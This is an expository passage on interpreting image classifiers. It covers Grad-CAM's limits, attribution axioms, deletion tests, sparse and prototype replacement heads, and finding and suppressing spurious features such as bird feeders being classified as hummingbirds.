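Then the expected Grad-CAM heat at any position is at least

((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖

where the feature maps measure h × w before pooling and h′ × w′ after it, and ‖m‖ is the length of the patch of picture at that position, as a list of brightness values. The bound is above zero wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the half that the network can't use.

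In the proof, the coefficients are random with mean zero, so the weighted sum at each position is equally likely to be positive or negative. Grad-CAM's final step replaces negative sums with zero, so the average is positive wherever any filter responds. This also holds behind the wall, because Grad-CAM uses the same coefficients at blocked and open positions.

This result applies to random weights, and a trained network could in principle have learned coefficients that keep the dead zone dark. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the fault matters in practice. Grad-CAM has this fault even though it passes a well-known check that a heat map changes when the network's weights are randomised, so passing that check doesn't rule the fault out.

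### Networks with average pooling

The masked network has a separate weight for every position of every feature map, whereas ResNet-50 averages each map before the head and so has only one weight per map and class. In ResNet-50, the gradient of logit k is therefore wₖⱼ/P at every position of map j, and Grad-CAM's averaging leaves it unchanged. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map in this design, apart from a constant factor that rescaling for display removes. They list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples of the design.

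The fault therefore can't arise in these networks if the map comes from the layer just before the pooling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend using a single linear layer in their theorem by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet, but ResNet's linear layer can't exclude the bottom of a map while using the top. They leave an extension to networks like ResNet for future work.

The choice of layer matters, though. Cai points out that a normalisation step and a ReLU usually come between the last convolutional layer and the pooling. The ReLU blocks small changes at some positions and passes them on at others, so gradients measured before it are no longer equal across a map. Cai tested both methods on ResNet-50 by keeping only the parts of each picture that the map highlighted and measuring how much the network's confidence fell. At the layer just before the pooling, XGrad-CAM and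 Grad-CAM were identical, and confidence fell by 14% on average. At the last convolutional layer, it fell by 17% for Grad-CAM and 40% for XGrad-CAM.

Even the exact map is exact only for positions in the feature map, not for pixels. In the masked network, the five open rows line up with the top 80 pixel rows but draw on 170. ResNet-50 has many more convolutional layers, so a position in its 7 × 7 map can draw on even more of the picture. Heat over a bird's head means that the evidence reached the network's classification head through that position, but the pixels that produced it may be some distance away.

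### Axioms and Shapley values

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) object to CAM even for networks with average pooling. In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, they test CAM against three axioms that earlier researchers proposed for any method that assigns credit to parts of an input, and find that it fails all three.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks that always give the same output get the same map. In the toy network, adding 1 to both classes' maps at every position raises both logits by 1 and doesn't change the probabilities. But it changes the displayed cat map, which is the raw map with negative values set to zero, divided by its maximum. The bottom-right position rises from 0.2/6.2, or 3% of full heat, to 1.2/7.2, or 17%.

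The displayed values violate sensitivity, which requires a nonzero value for any position that affects the output. The top right has a raw value of −0.8 and so lowers the cat logit by 0.2, but it shows no heat. The displayed values also violate completeness, which requires that they add up to the output, which for Kim and colleagues is the class's probability.

These failures come mostly from processing the map for display and from comparing it with the probability. The raw map in the table accounts for the whole logit and includes the negative value at the top right. The invariance problem is harder to dismiss, since it follows from using logits at all. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 would fix it, but the other two failures would remain. Taking the difference between two classes' maps would also fix the invariance problem, because a constant that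 shifts both maps cancels out.

Kim and colleagues' own method, CALM, changes the network instead. One branch estimates where the decisive cue is, and another estimates the class given each possible location. The network computes the probability of a class by multiplying the two estimates at each location and summing the products, which form the heat map. They tested CALM on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in one to three body parts, checking how well the difference between the two species' maps picked out those parts. CALM's average precision was 34.3%, against 29.6% for CAM. The test assumes that the network tells the species apart by the parts a birdwatcher would use, which it may not. With CALM, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.4% on ImageNet but rose slightly on the birds.

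Cai judges CAM more favourably, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the total when they join, taken over every possible joining order. Cai treats each position in the feature map as a member and the network's score as the earnings. Computing the shares exactly would take too many runs, so Cai approximates the score with a linear function, using its gradients. Each position's Shapley value then equals its HiResCAM value. Grad-CAM instead averages the gradients, which Cai defends because single gradients can be noisy. At the layer before average pooling, the two methods agree, and Cai calls the result optimal.

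Cai's argument doesn't really contradict that of Kim and colleagues. Shapley values also have to add up to the total, but Cai applies this requirement to the raw map and the logit, while Kim and colleagues apply it to the displayed map and the probability. For a network with average pooling, the Shapley argument adds little to the swap of sums, because the logit is already a plain sum over positions and each position adds the same amount in every order. For other networks, the argument depends on the straight-line approximation holding even when most positions are missing, far from where Cai measured the gradients. Cai's improved method, ShapleyCAM, adds a curvature correction, but on ResNet-50 it raised a combined quality score only from 78.64 to 78.77.

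### Checking maps by deleting pixels

A more direct check is to change the picture and rerun the network. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch at a time in each of 2,510 pictures and recorded how much the score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with Grad-CAM's heat maps and 0.208 with CAM's. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful than competing methods, but 0.254 is a weak correlation.

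*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) uses a now-common form of the test. The researchers deleted pixels from 200 pictures of hand signs, starting with the hottest, and averaged the probability of the predicted class over the course of the deletion. A lower average means that the map ranked important pixels higher. Grad-CAM scored 0.081, Grad-CAM++ 0.110 and a random order 0.211. The Grad-CAM++ maps looked sharper and fitted the fingers closely, but they left out parts of the hand that the network used. In Draelos and Carin's study with crowd workers, the bigger, smoother maps were less faithful, so neither sharpness nor smoothness is a good guide to whether a map is faithful.

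Beating a random order is a weak test. Grad-CAM would probably pass it on the masked network too, since most of its heat falls on pixels the network can use. Even a useless method can score well on other measures. Cai cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method that gives equal heat to every pixel except one. Three common measures check whether the network's confidence and heat map survive when the picture keeps only what the map highlights. Fake-CAM scores almost perfectly on all three because it leaves the picture nearly untouched. But on the masked network it would score about 49, while a correct map would score 0.

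## An ImageNet classifier reduced to a few features per class

The head's formula breaks each logit into exact contributions, but in ResNet-50 every logit is a sum of 2,048 of them, too many for a person to read. Wong and colleagues found that listing only the units with the largest weights for a class gives a poor picture of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They instead froze everything up to the penultimate layer, discarded the head, and trained a new one in which almost every weight is zero.

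### Training a head with few weights

Wong and colleagues first rescale each unit to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training pictures. Without this step, a unit with small activations would need a large weight to have the same effect, and would incur a larger penalty for it. They then look for the weights and biases that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ (−log pᵢ) + λ Σₖⱼ [ α|wₖⱼ| + (1 − α) wₖⱼ²/2 ]

where N is the number of training pictures and pᵢ is the probability that the head gives to the correct class of picture i. The first part measures how badly the head fits the labels. The second part, called the elastic-net penalty, makes every nonzero weight costly. The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the two terms. (The paper writes out the simpler version for predicting a number, with a squared error in the first part.)

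The absolute-value term produces the zeros. After each ordinary training step, the solver moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, say 0.1, and sets it to exactly zero if it would cross. A weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and a weight of 0.06 becomes 0. A unit therefore keeps a nonzero weight only if fitting the data keeps pushing that weight away from zero. The squared term shrinks each weight by a proportion instead, so 0.06 might become 0.057, and this term alone never brings a weight to exactly zero.

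The squared term helps when two units are near-copies. If they need a combined weight of 1, the absolute-value term is the same whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5. That term alone could arbitrarily drop either unit, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the dropped unit was irrelevant. The squares add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the squared term favours keeping both. This preference may be weak in practice, since Wong and colleagues set α to 0.99 when they timed their solver.

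The best λ is not known in advance, so Wong and colleagues fit a series of heads, called the regularisation path. They start with a λ just large enough to make every weight zero, then lower it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous solution. As λ falls, units gain nonzero weights one after another. To compare the heads, they set aside 10% of the training pictures and chose the sparsest head whose accuracy on those pictures was within 5% of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative. Fitting the full path for ImageNet took about six hours on one graphics card.

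The classifier was nearly as accurate when it used only about 20 to 30 of the 2,048 units for each class. The sparse head classified 72.24% of test pictures correctly, compared with 74.03% for the original, dense head.

### The ten largest weights

To test how much accuracy depends on the largest weights, Wong and colleagues measured it with only the ten largest weights for each class, and again with all the weights except those ten. The table gives the results for their image classifiers, in per cent. Places-10 is a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, and the "robust" networks were trained on pictures altered slightly to fool them.

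| Network | Dense: all | Sparse: all | Dense: top 10 | Sparse: top 10 | Dense: others | Sparse: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.03 | 72.24 | 58.46 | 69.78 | 55.22 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, wide ResNet | 77.07 | 73.48 | 72.42 | 73.45 | 48.75 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 61.23 | 59.99 | 28.99 | 45.82 | 34.65 | 19.83 |
| Places-10, ResNet-50 | 83.30 | 77.40 | 83.60 | 77.40 | 81.20 | 10.00 |
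| Places-10, robust ResNet-50 | 80.20 | 77.80 | 76.10 | 76.60 | 76.40 | 40.20 |

In the first row, the dense head loses more than 15 points of accuracy when it keeps only its top ten units, but it still reaches 55.22% without them. Explaining a class by its ten largest weights would therefore describe a noticeably worse classifier and omit units that can achieve most of the head's accuracy on their own. A list of ten units is a fair summary of the sparse head, which reaches 69.78% with only its top ten units and 10.84% without them.

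The contrast is sharper in some cases than in others. In the wide ResNet, the dense head keeps most of its accuracy with only its top ten units. On Places-10, those ten do slightly better than the whole head, but the other 2,038 units duplicate so much of the information that they reach 81.20% without them. A list of top units would therefore predict that network's answers well but mislead readers about which units are necessary. Using the sparse head also lowers accuracy more there, by nearly six points. In the robust ImageNet network, even the sparse head relies on more than ten units, and its top ten alone reach only 45.82%.

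Part of the dense head's loss may come from the test itself. The test ablates different units from each class's sum, which can put the classes' scores out of balance even if the remaining units carry enough information to choose correctly. It also ranks units by weight, even though a unit with a large weight contributes little when it hardly fires on a picture.

The most extreme failures came from language models. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, the dense head reached 53.10% accuracy using only its five largest weights, where guessing gives 50%, and 91.28% using only the remaining units. One of the top three units for positive sentiment responded to negative words. Wong and colleagues connect this to the credit industry, where lenders explain a decision by listing its principal reasons. Each reason on such a list can be accurate even if the list misdescribes the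 model as a whole.

*CI-CBM* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a classifier that scores a picture on several concepts and combines the scores linearly. With a dense final layer, the top-ranked concepts for an example picture each added little, and all the others together added more. This is a single example, but the comparison uses contributions rather than weights, so it avoids one weakness of the top-ten test.

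### Guessing the network's choice

A short list is useful only if people can understand it, so Wong and colleagues ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each task concerned one ImageNet class, but participants were not told which one. For each of five units that the head used for the class, they saw the unit's weight and a computer-generated picture that strongly activates it. They then chose which of three photographs best matched these patterns. The correct answer was the one to which the network gave the highest probability of the hidden class.

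The study covered 100 classes, with ten tasks for each class and head, and five people did each task. It used a robust ResNet-50 because generated pictures of such a network's units are easier to make out. The network's sparse head used about 39 units per class and had an accuracy of 57.65%.

| | Dense head | Sparse head |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Correct photograph belongs to the hidden class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
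| Correct photograph belongs to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so the dense head's units barely helped participants. They might have worked out the object from the pictures and then looked for it in the photographs. The bottom row covers tasks where this would not have given the right answer, because the photograph the network scored highest showed something else. People shown the sparse head's units still did much better than chance on these tasks.

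The comparison favours the sparse head in one respect. The five units were chosen at random from those with more than 5% of the largest weight for the class. They make up at least an eighth of the units the sparse head uses, but probably a tiny share of those in the dense head. The gap therefore reflects how little of a dense head five pictures can show, as well as how clear each picture is. People might have done better with the dense head's five largest weights, although on this same kind of network even the top ten reproduced less than half of its accuracy. At 63%, participants still misjudged the network in more than a third of tasks, even though the photographs were chosen to differ widely in the probability the network gave them.

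### An explanation of a different model

The sparse head is a new classifier, so an explanation of it need not hold for the original, even if their accuracies are similar. Accuracies of 74.03% and 72.24% guarantee only that both heads are right on at least 46% of pictures, and in principle they could disagree on all the rest. They surely agree far more often than that, since they take the same units as input, but they could still reach the same answer from different evidence. The duplication in the dense head makes this a real possibility. If two sets of units can each identify a class, the penalty may keep one set while the original relies on both.

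One option is to use the sparse model in place of the original. Its ImageNet accuracy is less than two percentage points lower, and its explanation is then exact, at least as far back as the penultimate layer. It is also easier to debug. For more than 30% of its ImageNet mistakes, setting a single unit to zero corrected the prediction. People could often see the cause of a mistake. When Wong and colleagues showed them misclassified photographs, each with a picture representing the top unit for the wrongly predicted class, they judged that unit's pattern to be present in 71% of the photographs, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen unit.

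The sparse head can also suggest faults to look for in the original model. Wong and colleagues tried this with a language model that flags toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it to stop treating words for religious and other identities as signs of abuse. The sparse head showed that the model now counted such words as evidence *against* toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences made the sparse version pass 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The original model passed 62.2% of the same altered sentences. That figure includes any sentences the original model had passed before the change, which weakens the evidence, but it suggests that the original model has the fault too.

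Other findings carried over less well to the original models. For the film-review model, Wong and colleagues used the sparse head's units to choose a word to swap in each sentence. The swap reversed the sparse model's prediction 73.1% of the time and the original's 52.2%. By editing photographs, they could consistently change the sparse head's prediction, but they could change the original's only in some cases. An interpretation of the sparse head is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers can test by changing the input and running the original.

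Using even fewer features per class moves the model further from the original. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports that the solver of Wong and colleagues reached only 58.0% accuracy on ImageNet with five units per class and frozen features, compared with 76.1% for the dense network. Norrenbrock and colleagues' own method selects 50 units, assigns exactly five to each class with equal weight, and then retrains the network, including the earlier layers, so that the units suit their classes. This recovers most of the loss, reaching 74.2%. A successor, *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), keeps 99% of the accuracy of an ordinary network.

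The resulting explanations are very short lists of units. In one network, the lists for Rottweiler and Doberman share four units and differ only in one that responds to the head. Consistent with this, the network mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a photograph that didn't show the dog's head. But retraining changed the units themselves, so these lists explain the retrained network and are weaker evidence about the original.

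A single unit can respond to more than one concept, so a list of five units may represent more than five concepts. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained a five-unit model on a mixture of bird and car photographs and found single units that responded to both. They split each unit according to which of the network's ReLUs were on or off when it fired, and this separated the birds from the cars perfectly. Splitting units also helped on ImageNet, where the model can return a set of candidate classes instead of one answer. To include the right class 88% of the time, the split version needed sets that were on average only 66% as large as the unsplit version's, presumably because a unit's response to one thing no longer raised the scores of classes associated with another.

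### Class averages in place of weights

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, also replace the head, but for a different reason. A head's weights for a class include one number per unit, as a feature vector does. One could therefore read them as a prototype, a typical example of the class, and the logit as a measure of how closely a picture resembles it. They show that an ordinary network with average pooling fits the formal definition of a model that classifies by comparison with prototypes, but they object that these built-in prototypes don't look like the data.

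Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a ResNet-34, the average cosine between a class's weights and the feature vectors of its own pictures was 0.48 on MNIST, 0.46 on STL10 (ten classes of everyday objects) and 0.51 on CUB-200 (200 bird species). A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The average feature vector of each class was much closer in direction to the feature vectors of its pictures, with average cosines of 0.88, 0.79 and 0.93 on the same three datasets.

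A head can classify well with such weights, as a small example shows. Suppose cats have activations of about (3, 2) and dogs about (2, 3). Weights of (1, −1) for cat and (−1, 1) for dog separate them perfectly, yet the cosine between the cat weights and a typical cat's activations is only 0.20. The cosine is low because both animals activate both units, and the weights cancel out that shared activation. Training rewards separating the classes and does not require a class's weights to resemble its typical activations.

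The cosine also depends on an arbitrary choice. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class adds the same amount to every logit, so no probability changes. If we add (3, 3) to both sets of weights, cat becomes (4, 2) and dog becomes (2, 4), and the cosine between the cat weights and a typical cat rises to 0.99. A low cosine is therefore a good reason not to read the weights as a typical example, but it doesn't show that the head classifies poorly. The shift is another problem for lists of top weights, because unit 2 now counts for cat instead of against it. Comparing classes avoids this problem, because the difference between their weights is (2, −2) both before and after the shift.

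Theory predicts a closer match once the shared part is removed. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that, late in training, each class's weights become proportional to the class's average feature vector minus the average over all classes. The head's predictions also approach those of a rule that picks the class with the nearest average. Ordinary training often stops short of this state. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, measured the mean squared distance between pictures' feature vectors and their class's weights, which would be 0 in a perfect match. With ordinary training, it was 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Training methods that compare only the vectors' directions reduced it to 0.12 or less.

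Boubekki and Clemmensen take their replacement head from *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023). The rest of the network stays frozen.

1. Collect the feature vectors of all training pictures of one class.
2. Divide them into a few groups, typically five, with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
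3. Keep the centres as the prototypes of that class, and do the same for every other class.
4. Give a new picture the class of the prototype nearest to its feature vector.

The training images closest to a prototype show what it represents, and several prototypes can cover different varieties of a class. With only one prototype p per class, a classifier that picks the nearest prototype would still be a linear head. The squared distance from a feature vector a to p is ‖a‖² − 2a·p + ‖p‖². Since ‖a‖² is the same for every class, the nearest prototype is the one with the highest a·p − ‖p‖²/2, which is a logit with weights p and bias −‖p‖²/2.

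The new head is almost as accurate as the original. Boubekki and Clemmensen report that, with five prototypes per class, it matches the original's 99.4% on MNIST and scores 85.6% instead of 86.1% on STL10 and 78.6% instead of 79.1% on CUB-200. They did not test it on ImageNet, and they name the computation needed to run k-means on large datasets as the method's main limitation.

They also moved the prototypes earlier in the network, so that each position in the picture is matched with a prototype and counts as a vote for a class. This shows which parts of a picture resemble which prototype. Accuracy on CUB-200 was 75.2% with the last feature maps before pooling. Adding the outputs of the two preceding blocks of layers made the maps more detailed but lowered accuracy to 52.8%.

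Gautam and colleagues accept that the k-means head creates another model and doesn't explain the original, an objection that also applies to the sparse head. They compared the two models using maps of the pixels that mattered to each. The divergence between the maps, which is 0 when they are identical, ranged from 0.09 to 0.72 across seven datasets, and was larger for prototype models trained from scratch. Some similarity is inevitable because the two models share every layer except the head. The maps can't show whether the original head reaches its answers by anything like comparing inputs with typical examples.

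## Bird feeders classified as hummingbirds

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for spurious features that a ResNet-50 had learned for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They kept the network's original head, rather than changing the classifier as the sparse and prototype heads do to make it easier to explain, and regrouped the head's 2,048 contributions to each class. One of their main examples is the hummingbird class, whose training photographs often include a feeder with parts that imitate flowers. Several networks label a photograph of such a feeder "hummingbird" even when it contains no bird.

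The researchers call a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough on its own to make the classifier choose a class when the class object is absent. A feeder that only makes the network more confident about a hummingbird that is present doesn't meet this definition. People also use context in this way.

Some harmful features lower test accuracy and others don't. Fireboats and fountains both have jets of water, but jets are more common in the fireboat photographs, so networks label many fountains "fireboat". These mistakes lower accuracy on an ordinary test set. A feeder without a bird belongs to no ImageNet class, so the test set is unlikely to reveal that networks classify feeders as hummingbirds.

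### Regrouping contributions within a class

The method starts with the contributions to one class. For class k and picture x, let c(x) be the list of all the products wₖⱼaⱼ, one per unit. Its entries add up to the logit minus the bias. Neuhaus and colleagues ran PCA on these lists, using only the training pictures of class k. Let m be the average list and v₁, v₂, … the directions that PCA finds. These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so they rebuild every list exactly:

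c(x) = m + Σₗ pₗ(x) vₗ, where pₗ(x) = vₗ · (c(x) − m)

Write S(v) for the sum of the entries of a list v. Summing the entries on both sides and adding the bias gives the logit:

zₖ(x) = Σₗ S(vₗ) pₗ(x) + S(m) + bₖ

The term αₗ(x) = S(vₗ) pₗ(x) is the contribution of component l. The last two terms are the same for every picture.

Suppose the hummingbird class has only two units, with average contributions of 3 and 2 and no bias, and PCA finds the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). A photograph with contributions of 5 and 2 has a logit of 7. It differs from the average by (2, 0), so p₁ is 1.6 and p₂ is 1.2. The entries of the two directions sum to 1.4 and −0.2, so the components contribute 2.24 and −0.24. Adding the constant, 5, gives the logit, 7.

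This version of PCA partly fixes a weakness of ordinary PCA, which can pick out variation that the head ignores, because a unit with zero weight for hummingbird now has no variation. The data can still vary a lot along a direction without affecting the logit if the direction's entries cancel out, but its α is then close to zero.

Running PCA within one class reveals subgroups of its training photographs. In the hummingbird class, the second component responds to the feeder, which is visible in 15% of the photographs. The third picks out another 15% that show part of a feeder.

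### Choosing components for people to judge

Each class has 2,048 components, too many for people to check, so Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 with the most variance in each class and generated a picture for each one. They started from plain grey and adjusted the pixels in 200 steps to raise α as far as possible, with a limit on the total change. They then kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the highest probability. Because they adjusted the pixels only to raise α, a high probability for a picture of a feeder suggests that the feeder alone is enough for the network to predict the class. The probability also depends on the logits of the other classes, which are left out when a single logit is split into components.

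The method needs an adversarially robust network, like the one in Wong and colleagues' study with crowd workers, because it generates pictures by raising α. In an ordinary network, tiny changes that look like noise to a person can raise α enormously, so the generated picture would be a meaningless pattern. A robust network is less sensitive to such changes, so raising α usually requires drawing something recognisable.

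A machine-learning researcher then looked at each component's generated picture and the five training photographs with the highest α, along with Grad-CAM heat maps for α. The researcher marked a component as spurious if

- the generated picture mainly showed an object that doesn't belong to the class
- the five photographs consistently showed the same object
- the heat was mostly off the class object.

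This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and the first reviewer marked 337 components as spurious. A second reviewer rejected 15 of them, which left 322 in 233 classes. The second reviewer checked only components the first had marked, so this step could catch components wrongly marked as spurious but not spurious components the first reviewer had missed.

AI systems can now take over this kind of judgement. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents audit the features of a classifier meant to detect collapsed lungs. An agent sees the five training X-rays on which a feature activates most strongly and scores the feature from 0 (clear evidence of the condition) to 10 (something clearly spurious, such as a medical device).

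### Photographs of a feeder without a bird

The search used a network that classifies only 57.4% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its faults might not exist in better networks, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that show the spurious feature without the class object, and tested three ordinary networks on them as well.

The researchers sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by α. For each class they illustrated, they checked the top 625 photographs that the robust network assigned to that class. They kept a photograph only if it didn't show the class object and all three ordinary networks gave it the same wrong label. This left between 77 photographs, for hummingbird, and 179, for freight car, where the spurious feature was graffiti. Many of the hummingbird photographs showed red flowers,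 so the component doesn't respond only to feeders. Because OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, the researchers found more on Flickr. All four networks labelled the selected feeder photographs "hummingbird".

Real photographs avoid two problems with masking a hummingbird out of a picture. A mask cut to the bird's shape still shows its outline, and a larger mask may hide much of the scene.

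However, Neuhaus and colleagues kept these photographs because the networks misclassified them, so they show that a feeder can trigger the label "hummingbird" but not how often it does. The networks also had to assign each photograph one of 1,000 classes, none of which is "bird feeder". This is less of a concern for the photographs that show bees on a feeder, because "bee" is an ImageNet class and the networks still labelled them "hummingbird".

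A smaller check gives a better idea of how often this happens. The researchers collected ten photographs of feeders without using any network to select them. The robust network labelled six of them "hummingbird", and its average probability for that class was 57%. It also labelled eight of ten photographs of buildings and canals "gondola", and seven of ten photographs of US flags "flagpole". These results cover very few photographs and only the robust network, but they suggest that the fault is common in that network.

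The researchers also used an image generator to add spurious features to existing photographs. Adding graffiti changed the robust network's prediction to "freight car", although no part of a freight car appeared. This is weaker evidence than the real photographs because the researchers also steered the generator towards a higher probability for "freight car", so the graffiti may not explain the whole change.

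### Scores on Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet to compare networks. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, and each feature comes from a different class. For each photograph, two people had to agree that it showed the feature but not the class object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the class. The requirement about predictions may make those four networks look worse than others on the dataset.

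The score for each class is an AUROC, which for hummingbird is the chance that a random test photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird probability than a random photograph from the spurious set. A network's overall score is the average over the 100 classes. The robust network scored 0.630. Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet ranged from 0.748 for a ResNet-101 to 0.882 for VOLO-D5, a transformer. Networks not used to choose the photographs also had the fault, which supports the researchers' view that it comes mainly from the training pictures.

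Training on more classes helped. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it can learn to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. The table compares three ways of training the same network designs.

| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |
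| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.893 |

Further training on ImageNet undid part of the gain in these networks. Two Swin networks improved instead, one of them from 0.808 to 0.877. Other large datasets gave similar results. EVA-Giant, the most accurate network tested (89.8%), scored 0.919. Some classes remained difficult even after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. Scores for flagpole, bakery, wing and pole, among others, could be as low as 0.5.

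A network can also have a high AUROC and still mislabel many images, because AUROC measures only the ranking. One ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 on "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting. It still labelled most of the handwriting photographs "quill" (71% or 76%; the paper gives both figures), but with less confidence than it had for real quills. It did worse on "puck", where it scored 0.69 and gave that label to all the spurious photographs. A puck is usually tiny or invisible in the photographs, so the network appears to have learned to recognise ice hockey instead.

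### SpuFix

The split of the logit also suggests a repair, which Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix. For each component that people marked as spurious, it subtracts the contribution from the class's logit whenever that contribution is positive:

new zₖ(x) = zₖ(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

The sum is over the spurious components of class k. This method changes no weights and requires no additional labeled images. Another approach is to retrain the head.

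SpuFix doesn't remove a feeder's effect completely, because α is zero for an average hummingbird photograph, not for one without a feeder. Suppose 15% of the training photographs contain a feeder, which adds 4 to the logit. The average contribution is then 0.6, so α is 3.4 with a feeder and −0.6 without one. SpuFix reduces 3.4 to 0 but leaves −0.6 unchanged, so a feeder still raises the logit by 0.6. In effect, SpuFix applies mean ablation only to photographs whose α is above the mean.

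To repair another network, SpuFix finds a matching direction in that network's contributions. It runs both networks on the class's training pictures and chooses the direction whose values vary most closely with the robust network's α. The researchers applied this to dozens of networks, including the following.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
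| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| EVA-Giant | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The repair barely reduces accuracy, but it helps the robust network far more than most others, probably because the matched directions capture only part of what the other networks use. Some of the robust network's lost accuracy may be a good sign, because in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the object is often missing from the cropped test picture, and a network could then give the expected answer only by relying on the surroundings.

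Both SpuFix and the dataset depend on α, so testing one on the other could be partly circular. The photographs collected without any network provide a separate test. After the repair, the robust network labelled three of the ten feeder photographs "hummingbird" instead of six, and the average probability fell from 57% to 13%. For flags, the wrong labels fell from seven to none. This is good evidence that the network uses these components, since changing only their contributions changed its predictions. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that it is less clear how well such fixes work when the object's size or position changes.

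### PCA components and single units

In an earlier search, *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined single units instead of combinations. They ranked the units of a robust ResNet-50 by average contribution to each class, then showed crowd workers pictures that strongly activated each of the top five. Five workers voted on whether each unit responded to the object or to something else, in which case it was spurious. Most workers judged the unit spurious in 160 of the 1,160 unit-class pairs, spread over 93 of the 232 classes studied.

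Ranking units by their average contribution can miss a feature that appears in only some pictures. In the example with made-up numbers, a unit that produces the whole feeder effect contributes 0.6 on average, so a unit that contributes 1 in every hummingbird photograph would rank above it. PCA would rank the feeder unit first, because its contribution varies and the other unit's doesn't.

Salient ImageNet's *Instance-wise soft segmentation masks for core and spurious features* covers 5,000 features across all of ImageNet. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, its unit search found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, about twice as many as their own PCA search. But the unit search could count a unit as spurious even if that unit wasn't enough to trigger the class. The unit search found no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including hummingbird. This comparison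 favours PCA because all 100 features came from the PCA search.

For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues ran PCA on the network that Singla and Feizi had used and took the top five components for each class. The single units were more repetitive than the PCA components. For "badger", three of the top five units had the same five most activating photographs. For "groom", four units responded to much the same thing, yet the crowd workers judged three of them spurious and one not. The PCA components for "groom" included separate ones for brides, ceiling lights and trees.

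The two searches also tested their findings differently. Singla and Feizi added noise to parts of pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. For "drake", noise on any spurious region lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any region of the duck itself lowered it by less than 5%. This shows that the network needs the surroundings to recognise a drake, but not that the surroundings alone are enough to produce the label, which is what makes a feature harmful.

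### What the PCA search can miss

PCA finds directions of variation, so it can miss a feature that appears in nearly every training picture of a class. Such a feature adds about the same amount to the logit each time, so its contribution ends up in the constant part of the logit, which SpuFix does not change. Averaging contributions, as Singla and Feizi did, is better suited to finding it.

The labelling rules also require a visible object away from the class object, which excludes features without a location, such as a colour tint. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions treated a red tint as evidence against melanoma. When they made the pictures redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

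The number of components may also limit what PCA finds. Dreyer and colleagues compared PCA with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each feature vector from a few of them. On CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, the autoencoder's directions matched 5,363 different labels, while the PCA directions matched fewer than 500. This was partly because the dictionary had 30,000 entries, whereas PCA can find only as many directions as the feature vector has numbers. They also didn't run PCA separately for each class, and doing so could have brought out rarer features.

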